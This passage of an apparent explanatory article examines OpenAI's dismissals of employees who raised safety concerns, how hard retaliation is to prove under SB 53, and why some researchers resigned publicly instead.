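After her dismissal, Wang wrote that she and her colleagues "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". She did not name the others in the posts Engadget quoted, but two earlier cases look similar. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after he sent the board a memo about poor security. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026) says she had also warned that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. OpenAI said she had discriminated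 against a male colleague. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reported that she called the accusation "absolutely false".

| Dismissal | What the employee had done | OpenAI's reason | The employee's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner, April 2024 | Criticised security in a memo to the board | Leaking information | He had removed the sensitive parts of the document |
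| Safety executive, January 2026 | Opposed a product launch and raised child-safety concerns | Sexual discrimination | It never happened |
| Three researchers, October 2026 | Pressed for models that people can monitor, and for outside scrutiny | Mishandling sensitive information | They shared nothing confidential outside OpenAI |

In each case the employee had raised a safety concern, and OpenAI gave a different reason for the dismissal, one that would be legitimate if true. Sayidali and colleagues wrote of the executive that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. A dismissal soon after an objection looks suspicious but is weak evidence by itself, because raising concerns is part of a safety employee's job. If an employee objects to something every month, a dismissal for any reason will come within about a month of an objection.

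An employer can also have more than one motive. An executive might be tired of a researcher's objections and sincerely believe he broke a rule. She might then investigate him harder than she would a colleague she liked and find a real breach. SB 53 deals with this fairly well, because the employee needs to show only that a protected report contributed to the decision. But he still needs evidence that it did, and the company holds most of that evidence.

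The best evidence would probably be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing. Its security team questioned more people than the three the company fired. If ten employees had used disappearing messages with outsiders and only the two who pressed hardest for METR's access lost their jobs, the rule would look like a pretext. If OpenAI dismissed everyone who had done so, including people who never mentioned safety, its account would be much more convincing. An answer to the House Democrats' question about other dismissals could provide some of this evidence, but they would also need to know who broke the rules and kept their jobs.

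Even employees who prove why OpenAI dismissed them might not be protected. If Aschenbrenner could prove that OpenAI blamed his memo for the dismissal, as he says it did, he would have strong evidence of motive, but in 2024 no law clearly protected a warning about security that was poor but legal, though the federal bill would. The executive's concerns about child safety would fall outside SB 53's list of catastrophic risks, so she would probably have to show that she had reported a suspected breach of the law. Korbak and Balesni face much the same difficulty, because firing them for talking too much to outside safety groups might not be illegal, even if OpenAI admitted in court that this was the reason.

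### Resigning in public

Two other researchers resigned as a warning. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. Afterwards, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed "pacing", a term Wang had coined for slowing AI development so that safety research could keep up.

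David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation within days of the three dismissals. He wrote in an essay for *The Atlantic* that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that the resulting failures were becoming more dangerous as the technology improved, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

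Coxon and Robinson chose when to speak, had time to work out what to say, and did not have to prove why they had left. The fired researchers had an equally serious warning, that companies were making their models harder to monitor, but they had to use part of their letter to deny a leak and explain how one of them had opened an executive's email. An employee who expects trouble may conclude that it is safer to quit before the company can accuse her of anything. She would then lose her salary and could no longer see what the company does next, and an evaluator like METR would lose someone inside who could explain what it was looking at.
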